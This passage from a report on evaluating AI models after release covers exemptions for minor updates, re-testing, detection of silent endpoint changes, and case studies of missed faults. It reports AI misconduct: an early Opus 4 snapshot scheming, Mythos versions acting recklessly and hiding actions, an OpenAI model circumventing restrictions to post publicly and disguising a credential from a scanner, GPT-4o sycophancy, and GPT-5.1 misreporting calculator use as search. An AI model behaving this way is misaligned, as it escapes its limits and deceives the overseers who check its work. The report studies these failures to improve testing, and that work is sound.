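| Step-change in capability, especially if the release depends on the result | Also examine and alter the model's internal activity, and inspect the safety filters directly | Also full internal reports, test transcripts and a breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days |

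More access helps evaluators find abilities that ordinary requests miss, and word probabilities give more precise results from fewer questions. But more access also increases the chance that someone leaks trade secrets or a way around the safeguards, and it takes company staff time to set up. Charnock and colleagues argue that companies could already provide the middle level safely, using confidentiality agreements and controlled interfaces that keep the weights on company servers.

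The proposal would require more of a provider than the Code does for some minor updates. The Code doesn't require outside evaluators for a version that qualifies as similarly safe, while the lowest of the proposal's three levels would still give them 20 business days. Outside evaluators have often had less time than that. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had one week with Claude Sonnet 4, and that two organisations had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

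To choose a level of access, the provider has to know how large the change is before the outside evaluators begin. A light-touch evaluation can provide a first estimate, but if that estimate is too low, the evaluators will have fewer ways to discover the mistake. The provider could reduce this problem by agreeing in advance to give them more access if they find something unexpected.

### The case for and against exemptions

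The main argument for exemptions is that full assessments take time and often repeat work. The model cards for Gemini 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash appeared 17 and then 14 business days apart, both shorter than the 20 days that suit most evaluations. Delaying an update can also affect safety, because some updates strengthen safeguards. For example, Google DeepMind reports that Gemini 3.6 Flash resists jailbreaks better than its predecessor.

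Exemptions also save specialists' time. Few people can judge whether a model's advice on growing a virus would work in a laboratory. If they spend four weeks assessing a version whose only change is that it writes shorter answers, they have less time for one that can now use laboratory software. Under the Code's recitals, scrutiny should be proportionate to the risk, which supports this reasoning.

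The main argument against exemptions is that a provider has to know an update is harmless before it can justify less testing. Benchmarks can support that judgement only for the abilities they measure. A new version with the same scores might be more persistent, behave differently in a team of agents, or be easier to jailbreak in another language. The third condition in Appendix 2 covers propensities and safeguards, but only differences the provider already knows about, and a provider that tests less is less likely to know about them.

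Commercial incentives make this worse, because the company that benefits from an early release also chooses the reference model and the benchmarks, and decides whether an increase is minor. If the update qualifies for the exemption, outside evaluators and readers of the public summary lose their chance to catch a mistake, which leaves the AI Office as the main external check. The office receives the Model Report by the time of release, or up to 15 business days later, so it may have to question the exemption after people have started using the model.

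These objections are weakest when the new version scores well below its reference and the reference is far below any alert threshold. A compressed model that does worse on every relevant test is a good example, provided its safeguards still work. The objections are much stronger when the reference has already reached an alert threshold, or when the new version has improved sharply at related tasks such as programming. In those cases, a provider could reuse its old risk scenarios and test designs while rerunning the tests for the affected risks and keeping the outside evaluators.

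## Re-testing a model that is already in use

After releasing a model, a provider may leave its weights unchanged for months while changing almost everything around them. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) lists the components that a single model name can cover: the weights, system prompts, a retrieval system that looks up documents, filters against misuse, settings for generating answers, hardware and serving software. Providers update these components on their own schedules, often without changing the name. A test result from launch day may therefore no longer describe the product in use.

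### What can change while the weights stay the same

The table matches each kind of change to a quick test. The Code sets no frequencies, so the ones here are suggestions.

| What changes | How the risk can change | Quick test | When to run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt (the provider's standing instructions) | An instruction to finish tasks without asking questions can make the model act more rashly | Refusal test and a short automated audit | Before each change goes live |
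| Tools and permissions | The model can act on knowledge it already had | Short tasks with the new tool, then an audit with all tools together | Before each launch |
| Thinking time | Longer reasoning and more attempts solve harder tasks | Tool tasks at the new limit | Whenever the default or maximum rises |
| Safety filters | A weaker filter leaves more to the model's own refusals | Known jailbreaks and harmless requests, sent through the finished product | After each change, and monthly |
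| Serving software and hardware | Lower numerical precision or a bug can alter answers, including refusals | A small sample of the regular tests | After each change, with an automatic daily check |
| New jailbreaks | Safeguards that used to work stop working | The new jailbreak, combined with a standard list of harmful requests | Within days of a credible report, and monthly |
| Better ways of using the model | Users get more out of the same weights | Tool tasks with the best scaffold available | Every three to six months |

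The provider makes the first five changes itself, so it can test before or just after each one. New jailbreaks and better scaffolds come from outside the company, so tests that cover them need fixed dates.

Some of these tests only work on the finished product. Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests and a filter stops 95% of the harmful answers that remain, so 0.5% of harmful requests get a harmful answer. If an update lowers the filter's rate to 80%, that share rises fourfold to 2%, but a refusal test on the bare model would give the same score as before.

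### Four kinds of re-testing

*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems in use, separates four activities, done at different intervals to establish different things, since running every test all the time would be wasteful.

| Activity | When | What it establishes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar review | When evidence or an authorisation expires | Whether the evidence is still current | Staff check whether six-month-old tests still describe the product |
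| Continuous monitoring | Continuously to monthly, by computer | Whether a signal has crossed a preset threshold | The number of blocked weapons requests doubles in a day |
| Scheduled challenge | Monthly to yearly | Whether safeguards and monitors still work under realistic failure | Staff send known jailbreaks through the live product |
| Event-triggered reassessment | After a change, an incident or a near miss | Whether particular evidence still holds | Staff rerun the tool tasks after adding a web browser |

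Monitoring a filter can't replace testing it. If the filter raises no alerts for a day, perhaps nobody attacked, or perhaps it has stopped working. Staff can check whether it still works by sending it 60 harmful requests. Even if it stops all 60, the 95% confidence interval for its failure rate extends to 6%.

For the most serious risks, Srivastava suggests a daily automatic check, a weekly review by a person, a monthly test of the safeguards and a new authorisation at least every 90 days. For the least serious, the automatic check is monthly and the other three steps are yearly. Srivastava offers these intervals as illustrative defaults and has not tried the framework on a real system. Its main example is an invented customer service agent that pays refunds.

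### A routine for re-testing

A provider could combine these activities in the following routine:

1. At release, record the full configuration, including the system prompt, tools, filters, token limits and serving software.
2. Run a fixed set of tests at once and again every month, and save the result on each question.
3. Each month, add new questions from a hidden pool, and retire them after use.
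4. After a configuration change, rerun the tests whose results depend on the part that changed.
5. Once or twice a year, test the old model again with the newest methods.
6. If a score passes the alert threshold, investigate as for a new version.

A fixed set of questions makes results comparable over time. Because the model's weights also stay the same, a lasting difference in scores has to come from the configuration or the test setup.

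A hidden set of test items protects the re-test against leaks. A model with frozen weights can't memorise a question that leaks after release, but it can look up the answer if it has web search, and engineers can tune a filter on the exact jailbreaks in the test. If a filter stops 97% of the fixed jailbreaks but only 81% of the new ones, it may work better on the test than against real attacks. The new jailbreaks could also just be harder, so evaluators should also run them on a saved copy of the launch configuration.

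For step 4, Srivastava asks staff to list the parts that each test result depends on and how strongly it depends on each one. The default response then depends on the size of the change.

| How much the result depends on the part | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Review | Retest | Result no longer valid |
| Relevant | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Peripheral | No effect | No effect | Review |

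A jailbreak test of the finished product depends critically on the safety filter, so a major filter update invalidates the old result. A biology exam given to a version without safeguards doesn't depend on the filter, so its result stands. If staff have listed no dependencies for a result, any change larger than a patch calls for a retest. The scheme doesn't account for the combined effect of many small patches, and Srivastava leaves each organisation to set its own limit. A provider might rerun every test after ten patches or three months, whichever comes first.

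Re-elicitation (step 5) corrects old results that were too low. Suppose a model scored 40 on a set of tool tasks at launch and scores 52 a year later with a newer scaffold and a larger token budget. Even though the weights are identical, a gain like this may be grounds for a new full assessment under Measure 7.6. If time is short, the provider should start with the old models that have the most users or the widest permissions.

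### How outsiders detect a silent change

Customers, researchers and outside auditors usually see only a model's public interface, and the labels there don't reliably show whether the model has changed. One of OpenAI's older interfaces returns a "system fingerprint" with each answer, which is supposed to identify the configuration that produced it. In spring 2026, Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 fingerprints for six model names over two months, always using the same prompt and settings. Each name returned between 37 and 223 different fingerprints, and no fingerprint appeared in more than 18.8% of a name's answers. This was true even for names that include a date and supposedly refer to a fixed version. To check whether a model has changed, an auditor therefore has to compare its behaviour over time.

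The best-known early comparison is a 2023 study of ChatGPT by Chen, Zaharia and Zou. According to *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026), the study found that the behaviour of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed substantially over several months, with shifts in accuracy, formatting and safety behaviour. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) note that the approach takes thousands of queries and that the study compared versions that were openly different. The study did not provide a way to detect an unannounced update with few queries.

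#### Comparing two samples of answers

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a statistical test for whether a service's answers differ from those of a reference. The auditor compares a sample of answers from the service today with a sample from the reference, such as the same service last month. In their experiments, Gao and colleagues asked the model to continue 25 snippets of Wikipedia and collected about ten answers of up to 50 tokens for each.

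The test counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. It then calculates

distance = (average match between two old answers) + (average match between two new answers) − 2 × (average match between an old and a new answer).

If two old answers match at 12 positions on average, two new answers also match at 12, and an old and a new answer match at only 9, the distance between the old and new sets is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. The distance should be about zero if the model hasn't changed. To check whether 6 could be due to chance, the auditor pools the answers, splits them randomly into two groups many times, and counts how often the distance is 6 or more.

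With ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% against changes such as lower precision and hidden watermarks. It could also detect fine-tuning on computer code, even though all the prompts came from Wikipedia. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues used it to audit 31 endpoints (the addresses at which companies offer a model) for four of Meta's Llama models. Each audit cost less than $1. Eleven endpoints gave answers that differed statistically from those of Meta's published weights.

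However, the later paper *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports that the test's power stayed below 20% when a provider served a smaller model at lower precision. Installations of the same model could also differ considerably, even at a reputable host, because they used different serving software. An auditor could mistake this variation for a different model.

#### Tracking token probabilities

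Before a model picks a token, it calculates a probability for every token it could write. Some interfaces return the logarithms of the highest probabilities, usually the top 5 to 20. These contain much more information than the chosen token alone.

In a very small test by Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, the auditor sends the single letter "x", asks for one token back and records the log probabilities. These vary a little even when the model has not changed, partly because the servers process other people's requests at the same time. The auditor therefore averages several responses from each period and measures how far each token's average has moved. If three tokens have moved by 0.4, 0.2 and 0.3, the test statistic is their mean, 0.3. Random shuffling again shows whether a gap of that size could be due to chance.

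Sending one such request every hour costs about $0.14 a year at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices. The main drawback is that only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, returned log probabilities.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, get around this with "border inputs", prompts for which two tokens are almost equally likely to come first in the reply. With randomness set to its minimum, the model sometimes gives one token and sometimes the other. A tiny change to the model breaks the tie, and only one of the tokens still appears. The auditor finds border inputs by trial and error, samples each 50 times as a reference, and later sends five of them three times each to check for a change. About three quarters of 131 commercial endpoints had at least one border input.

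The table compares the methods on slightly altered copies of small open models. A detection score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and a score of 1 means the method perfectly separates changed models from unchanged ones.

| Method | What the auditor sends | What the auditor compares | Cost of hourly checks for a year | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam | 100 algebra questions | Accuracy on each question | $332 | 0.88 |
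| Two-sample test | 25 prompts for 50-token answers | Matching tokens | $146 | 0.67 |
| Log-probability tracking | "x", for a one-token answer | Average log probabilities | $0.14 | 0.92 |
| Border inputs | 5 prompts, 3 times each, for one-token answers | Which tokens appear | $2.20 | 0.90 |

The score for border inputs comes from a later, larger set of altered models, so it isn't strictly comparable with the others. The teams behind the two cheapest methods also built the benchmark, which favours methods that detect very small changes. Log-probability tracking reliably detected the deletion of about 0.1% of a model's weights, while the exam needed about 6% and the two-sample test 50%. Log-probability tracking could also detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning on one conversation, though it was much less sensitive to LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning that changes the weights less.

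#### What these methods have found

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues checked 189 endpoints every hour for a total of more than four months and flagged 37 likely changes. When they asked four companies about some of these changes, two said they could not share details and two did not reply. Border inputs revealed 8 lasting changes on 53 endpoints in 23 days. One host's public changelog confirmed one of these changes, in which the host had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different model with 14 billion.

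The tracking found no change on any of 19 OpenAI endpoints. One was a dated version of GPT-4o, for which Ristea and Mavroudis later counted 129 fingerprints. The two studies cover different months, but together they suggest that a provider can constantly rearrange its servers with little effect on the model's first token.

Newer methods test for particular changes. *AgentProv* (2026) compares which tools a model chooses, and *KBF* (2026) uses questions at the edge of a model's knowledge, to catch resellers who substitute a cheaper model. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) audits thinking time. *You've Changed* (2025) compares linguistic features of longer texts and can also detect subtle prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in the model's input.

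A provider that wants to hide a change could defeat all of these methods by recognising the auditor's prompts and answering them with the old model. Ristea and Mavroudis describe a stronger alternative called attestation. Secure hardware signs each answer together with a record of the exact configuration, so any change to the configuration changes the record. But the provider has to cooperate, and the infrastructure for attestation does not yet exist at commercial scale.

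### Why a detected change is not yet a change in risk

These methods are designed to react to any difference, so new chips or a software upgrade can trigger them. In one of the 37 cases, the text of the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in how the service splits text into tokens. The methods can also detect a single step of fine-tuning on an ordinary conversation, which is very unlikely to teach a model anything about weapons.

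Missing a change that affects risk is more dangerous than flagging one that doesn't. An auditor who tracks the model's answer to the prompt "x" would not notice if the provider switched off a filter that acts only on biology requests, because that filter has no effect on the answer. The auditor would also miss a new jailbreak, or a tool that the provider has given only to some customers.

Change detection works best as a trigger for a light-touch evaluation, and Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues suggest using alerts to start a closer investigation. They found 0.86 changes per endpoint per year, so a regulator watching 100 similar endpoints could expect about 86 alerts a year. If each alert led to a set of tests like the earlier biology example, at up to $100 a set, the computing would cost at most about $8,600 a year. Most of the total cost would be staff time to read the results.

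### How monitoring and tests feed each other

Providers also learn about a released model from the people who use it. Measure 3.5 of the Code, in the Future of Life Institute's copy, gives eleven examples of post-market monitoring methods. They include:

- user feedback, anonymous reporting channels and incident forms;
- rewards for people who find flaws, and public leaderboards;
- searches of software repositories, known malware, forums and social media for signs of how people use the model;
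- analysis of inputs and outputs in ways that protect privacy;
- records of users who break the rules, and of any incidents that follow;
- checks on things outsiders can't see, such as hidden written reasoning.

A provider that builds the model into its own products has to monitor it there too.

User reports show that a failure can happen but not how often it does. Suppose twelve users report that a certain role-play prompt gets a model to help with hacking. The prompt might work half the time or once in a thousand attempts. The provider can find out by testing the prompt with 300 harmful requests. Suppose it works for 54 of them, or 18%. If the logs show about 2,000 attempts last month, the provider can combine the two figures to estimate that around 360 succeeded, provided the test requests resemble the real ones.

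The prompt then goes into the fixed test set, and variations on it go into the hidden pool. Srivastava describes a similar loop with six stages: discover, reproduce, contain, fix, verify and learn. An organisation hasn't completed the last stage until it has changed at least one thing about its evaluation. If the possible harm is serious, someone outside the team that made the fix has to verify it.

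Test results can guide monitoring too. If re-testing shows that a new scaffold makes an old model much better at breaking into servers, staff can search the logs for people using that scaffold.

Usage data also shows whether the tests resemble real use. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) points out that teachers and software developers use the same model very differently, so an average over all users can hide a problem in one group. People can read only a small fraction of the data. *CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) describes a method by other researchers that combines computer-generated labels with a small number of true labels, and limits false alarms even when staff check the results continuously.

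A lack of user reports is weak evidence of safety, because someone who gets useful help with a weapon won't report it. For such risks, the provider has to rely mainly on tests, logs and outside researchers.

### Access for outside evaluators

Under Measure 3.5, signatories must give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to a released model, unless it qualifies as similarly safe to a reference model. For each systemic risk, evaluators must get access to the most capable version on the market, its written reasoning if available, and the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards.

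The provider must publish its criteria for selecting evaluators. It may use their results only to assess and reduce systemic risk, and it can't train on their tests without permission. It must not retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators who follow certain rules, such as not misusing user data or creating significant risks to public safety. It can delay publication of a finding by at most 30 business days, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for example because publication would materially increase the risk.

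Thirty business days is six weeks, which is longer than the gaps between some recent releases. A finding about one version may therefore become public only after its successor is on sale. The measure also doesn't specify how many evaluators are adequate or require the provider to tell them when it changes the configuration. An evaluator who spends two months on a study would benefit from running a lightweight change detector alongside it, to check that the first and last results come from the same system.

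### Open-weight models after release

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them, train the model to stop refusing requests, add tools or run it at lower precision. The developer can't see those copies, install a filter on them or take them back. Even companies that host an open model under its original name often alter it. Log-probability tracking flagged 37 changes, 34 of them on open-weight models.

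The law only partly covers people who remove a model's refusals, because doing so takes far too little computing to make them the model's provider. The Code therefore puts more weight on what the developer does before release. Safeguards must be robust enough for the way the developer plans to distribute the model, including against people who fine-tune it to remove them. The Code suggests holding back the weights at first as one option. Its security commitments for a model end when the weights become public, because they no longer need protection from theft.

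Before publishing weights, a developer should fine-tune a copy to remove its refusals and run the capability tests on it, because some users will remove them too. A refusal test on the original is weak evidence of what those users will be able to do. After release, the developer could check public repositories every three months for modified versions, test the most popular ones, and repeat the tests on the original with the latest scaffolds. The developer can't recall published weights, but it can use bad results to warn defenders, such as the maintainers of vulnerable software, and to help decide whether to publish the next model's weights.

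Open weights make some re-testing easier. Publishing them is one way a developer can give outside evaluators access under the Code. An evaluator who has saved a copy knows that it won't change and can test it again years later with methods that didn't exist when the model was released. An auditor can also use that copy as the reference when checking whether a hosting company is really offering that model.

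## What interim tests have caught and missed

Developers publish few results from interim tests, so the known cases are a poor guide to how often such tests work. Engineers can fix a problem that a test catches in a snapshot without users ever hearing of it, whereas a missed problem becomes news if users notice it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company describes its safety testing in public system cards for "big new launches", which leaves out smaller updates.

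Suppose ten updates each contain a serious problem and a developer's tests catch nine. If the developer publishes only one of those catches and the tenth problem makes the news, the public record contains one catch and one miss, so tests that caught 90% of the problems appear to have caught half. The record can also make tests look better than they are, because some misses never become public, and nobody knows which of the two errors is larger.

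Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* describes targeted tests of Claude Opus 4.1, an incremental update to Claude Opus 4, to verify that its risk profile had stayed the same. Staff sent the model single requests, some that clearly broke the usage rules and some that were harmless but touched on sensitive subjects. They had added policy areas and replaced a few prompts since testing Opus 4, so the old and new scores are comparable only if they also ran the revised test on Opus 4.

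### Early snapshots of Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 after testing many snapshots from its training. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), staff generally ran every evaluation on each snapshot, with and without extended reasoning where possible. They tested versions with broad safety training, versions without safeguards, and the final release candidates.

The tests revealed at least two problems. First, an early snapshot was far too willing to obey harmful instructions in a system prompt. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that the same snapshot schemed, meaning that it pursued hidden aims. *Notes on Claude 4 System Card* quotes Anthropic's view that the excessive obedience was the main but not the only reason for the scheming. Second, an early snapshot sometimes took on the persona of a deceptive AI from Anthropic's published research. Anthropic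 attributes this to transcripts of that research in the training data, in a passage that the software developer Willison quotes.

Anthropic's specialists passed their findings to the fine-tuning team while training continued, and the team improved later versions. Tests on the finished model then found a smaller problem. Opus 4 responded harmlessly to 98.43% of clearly harmful requests, compared with 98.96% for the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic attributes the drop partly to the new model's greater ability in biology. When staff reran the biology requests with stronger safeguards, the safeguards blocked every harmful answer. Anthropic used tens of thousands of prompts per model; a test of 200 requests could not have detected a change of half a percentage point.

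An early test that catches a severe fault can still miss subtler ones. *Notes on Claude 4 System Card* observes, from auditing experience, that when an audit turns up many obvious problems, nobody has time to look for the subtle ones. Some of Apollo's findings may have had other causes that the obedience problem hid. The remedy is to repeat the same test after the fix.

Scores also varied between snapshots with no steady trend. Some snapshots did better on weapons tests and others on cyber or autonomy tests, so Anthropic gave its decision-makers the scores achieved by any snapshot, not only the final model's. A provider that tests a single snapshot halfway through training could easily pick one that is weak in the area that matters.

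### Checks before and during staff use

Early signs in training suggested that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, would have very strong general capabilities. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company was concerned enough to hold its first 24-hour alignment review before wide internal use, to check that the model would not damage internal systems. The model passed, and staff began using an early version on 24 February.

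Problems appeared later. *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, a forum post that reproduces part of the card, quotes Anthropic on rare cases in which the model took reckless measures to finish a difficult task. In a few of these, earlier versions also seemed to hide what they had done. A one-day review is poorly suited to finding such rare behaviour. If a model acts recklessly in one task out of 10,000, reviewers who run 2,000 tasks have about an 18% chance of seeing it at all. The review was better suited to ruling out frequent misbehaviour, which would have been the most urgent danger when hundreds of staff began using the model.

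OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company's existing pre-deployment tests also missed several kinds of failure in an internal model trained to work alone for very long periods. The failures came to light when a limited group of staff used the model under monitoring. In one case, the model had instructions to post its results only on an internal messaging service, but it spent about an hour finding a way around its restrictions and then posted the results on a public website. Earlier models had given up when they met the same obstacle. In another case, the model disguised a login credential so that a security scanner would not recognise it.

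OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It also trained the model to remember instructions over long sessions and built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause the work. Staff then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It restored limited access and, several weeks later in July 2026, reported that it had seen no serious circumvention since. It did not say how long the pause lasted.

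OpenAI presents this as a success for gradual release, and the limits on access did let staff stop the model early. The company also quickly withdrew the public post, but other researchers had already seen the method in it and built on it. Replaying known failures is also an easy test of the safeguards, since engineers designed them with those failures in mind.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

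On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals used in training. The resulting model was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

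OpenAI had run four kinds of check before the launch:

- **Offline evaluations**, which are fixed sets of questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality, generally looked good.
- **Safety evaluations** concentrated on harm by malicious users and on answers to high-stakes questions, such as those about suicide.
- **A/B tests**, in which a small share of users tried the new version, suggested that people liked it.
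- **Hands-on testing** by experienced staff produced the only warning. Some testers felt that the model's behaviour was "slightly" off.

None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time and its published rules for model behaviour discouraged it. The hands-on testers did not explicitly flag it either, and some were more concerned about a change in the model's tone and style. OpenAI weighed good quantitative results against a few people's unease and launched the update.

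The user trial was weaker evidence than it seemed because its measures included thumbs-up ratings, which the update had trained the model to earn. A model that flatters people will probably do well in both the training and the trial. A larger trial would have measured users' approval more precisely without revealing the flattery.

Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Any provider that runs a light test on each small change but does not test the combination faces the same risk.

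OpenAI found the problem over the weekend by monitoring early use and reading user feedback. By Sunday 27 April the company was sure there was a problem, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took around 24 hours. Users had the flattering model for about three days before the first fix and up to five days in total.

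Afterwards OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to treat behaviour problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is testers' impressions and A/B results are good. It planned a trial phase for volunteers and said it would announce even subtle updates. The new launch rule matters more than the sycophancy tests for catching unforeseen faults, because testers can sense a problem that no one has written a test for.

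### Replaying old conversations

OpenAI has since tried a broader kind of quick test. Staff take recent conversations, with identifying details removed, and replace the old model's last reply with one from the new model. They search the new replies for misbehaviour to estimate how common it will be after release. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports results from about 1.3 million conversations with models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4.

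GPT-5.1 reached users with a fault that OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which the model used its web browser as a calculator but presented the action as a search. It was the only new kind of misalignment the researchers identified in the conversations they studied. OpenAI later applied the replay method to GPT-5.1 and found that it would have revealed the fault before release. This result is retrospective, so it shows what the method can detect when researchers already know a problem exists.

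The comparison with OpenAI's usual tests is more informative because it covers 20 kinds of misbehaviour rather than a single publicized one. For GPT-5.4, the researchers also registered their predictions in advance. When the rate of a behaviour changed substantially between models, the replays predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*. The usual tests were hardly better than guessing, at 54%.

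That figure is discouraging for light-touch evaluations built from difficult prompts. It may partly reflect the fact that such prompts are meant to provoke rare and severe failures, and a model can get better at resisting them while becoming slightly less honest in everyday use. OpenAI also ran the comparison on its own method. Even so, it was using these tests for system cards and launch decisions.

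The replays caught a problem in 2026. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI had it use simulated tools to continue 120,000 coding sessions in which staff had used GPT-5.4, and found that it was more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories. OpenAI says the method has influenced its safeguards and release decisions in general, but doesn't describe what it changed for GPT-5.5.

However, OpenAI does not expect replays of past conversations to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a sample of one million has about a 10% chance of containing it. Past conversations may also be a poor guide to what people will ask of a model with new tools. The typical estimate from replays was off by a factor of 1.5, and the worst were off by a factor of about ten.

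### The Grok prompt of July 2025

A provider can change a model's behaviour drastically without retraining it. At about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July 2025, xAI updated the code that connects its Grok model to the social network X, and accidentally added old instructions to the model's prompt. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that by the next day the chatbot was posting antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler, sometimes unprompted.

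xAI's usual procedure has two stages. Staff first test the underlying model, then connect it to X and test the whole system, including the system prompt and tools, against the kinds of people who use the site. *Groks instructies*, a web page that reproduces xAI's full statement, contains this description but no mention of any test on the update of 7 July. The most likely explanation is that the update looked like routine software maintenance and therefore triggered no test. Repeating the first stage would not have helped, because the model itself had not changed and xAI's other services worked normally.

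Staff noticed the replies on the morning of 8 July and switched the chatbot off at about 3:13 pm, after 16 hours. To find the cause, they removed parts of the instructions and observed the effect. They blamed three lines, which told the model not to fear offending people who are politically correct, to follow the tone and context of a post, and to reply like a human. The second line made the model continue any hatred already in a thread.

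xAI deleted the instructions, reorganised the system and published the new prompt. It also tested the repaired version on simulations of the posts that had set off the worst replies, and added monitoring and checks before release. A few dozen such posts, sent through the finished product after every software change, would probably have been enough to catch the fault within minutes. But someone would have had to include hostile threads in the test, since polite questions might have received normal answers.

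### Anthropic's serving faults of August and September 2025

Three software faults made Claude's answers worse in late summer 2025, although Anthropic had not changed the models' weights. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* gives the dates.

| Fault | Began | Models affected | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for much longer texts | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | From 4 September |
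| A wrong setting inserted stray characters and errors into answers | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | 2 September |
| New code for choosing words exposed a compiler fault | 25–26 August | Haiku 3.5, and probably some others | 4 September; 12 September for Opus 3 |

The routing fault at first affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic spread work across its servers made the fault more common, and it affected 16% of requests in the worst hour. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. The third fault appeared after engineers removed an old workaround because they thought they had solved the underlying problem. The workaround had been hiding a deeper problem.

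Anthropic ran benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measures throughout, and it released changes to small groups first. These checks missed the problems users were reporting. The company says this happened because its evaluations were noisy, Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and the faults had different symptoms on different platforms.

An average score can hide such a fault. As a rough example, suppose a model normally solves 40% of the tasks in a test, but only 20% when requests go to the wrong server. If 0.8% of requests are affected, the average falls by 0.16 points. If 16% are affected, as in the fault's worst hour, it falls by 3.2 points. The paired tests described earlier reliably detect changes of about 9 points with 200 items and 4 points with 1,000, so both would usually miss the fault even then. Some users were still badly affected, because the system tended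 to keep sending the same person to the same wrong server.

Complaints began in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish them from the usual complaints. It opened an investigation late that month. Its privacy rules slowed the work by limiting when engineers could read conversations that users had not reported. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the public incident log, lists the incident as resolved on 17 September, six weeks after the first fault began.

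Anthropic then built evaluations that separate working installations from broken ones more reliably, added a check for unexpected characters, and decided to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers. The published account concerns quality and reports no effect on safeguards, but a fault that disabled a safety filter for 0.8% of requests would be just as hard to detect in an average.

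### The hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic decided against a general release and instead offered it to selected organisations for defensive work. Its interim tests therefore revealed the ability before the public got access. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported on 29 March, nine days before the announcement, that Anthropic was warning government officials about the model.

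It is less clear that any test gave advance warning of the jump. The early signs in training that Anthropic mentions concerned general capabilities and led to an alignment review. The company says it found the leap in cyber ability when testing the model itself. Others had already seen cyber ability rising quickly. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026), from the policy institute IAPS, notes that Claude Opus 4.6 had marked a notable jump in February. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* calls the model a step up in a field already improving rapidly.

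Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model exploits known flaws. On this combined measure, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. Its benefit for finding flaws was harder to establish. Companies with access recorded many more serious flaws in April and May, but they were also spending much more on the search. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of software, received one report of a minor flaw and four false alarms.

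Epoch AI found that an early snapshot of Mythos Preview was close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in cyber ability, while the April version was much stronger. Someone who tested only the early snapshot would have underestimated the model that Anthropic's partners received. Epoch AI also found that several of the benchmarks first used to compare the April version with GPT-5.5 were close to saturated, which made the gap between the models look small. One of them was CyberGym, the most demanding of the three suites in the example by Mougan and colleagues. Much of the difference became visible only on harder benchmarks that appeared later.

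In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that a later model had not crossed the company's higher threshold for biological weapons, but doubted that such tests would catch a step change in advance. The history of Mythos Preview partly supports this doubt. A test can measure an ability that a snapshot already has, but evaluators have to extrapolate to anticipate the next snapshot, and a step change by definition departs from the trend.

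Safety margins have the same weakness. A provider that tests every three months might set its alarm threshold low enough to allow for three months of normal progress. If the next model is also seven months ahead of trend, the margin needs to cover ten months, or sixteen at the upper end of Epoch AI's interval. More frequent tests with unsaturated tasks are probably better protection than a margin that wide.

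### The Hugging Face break-in

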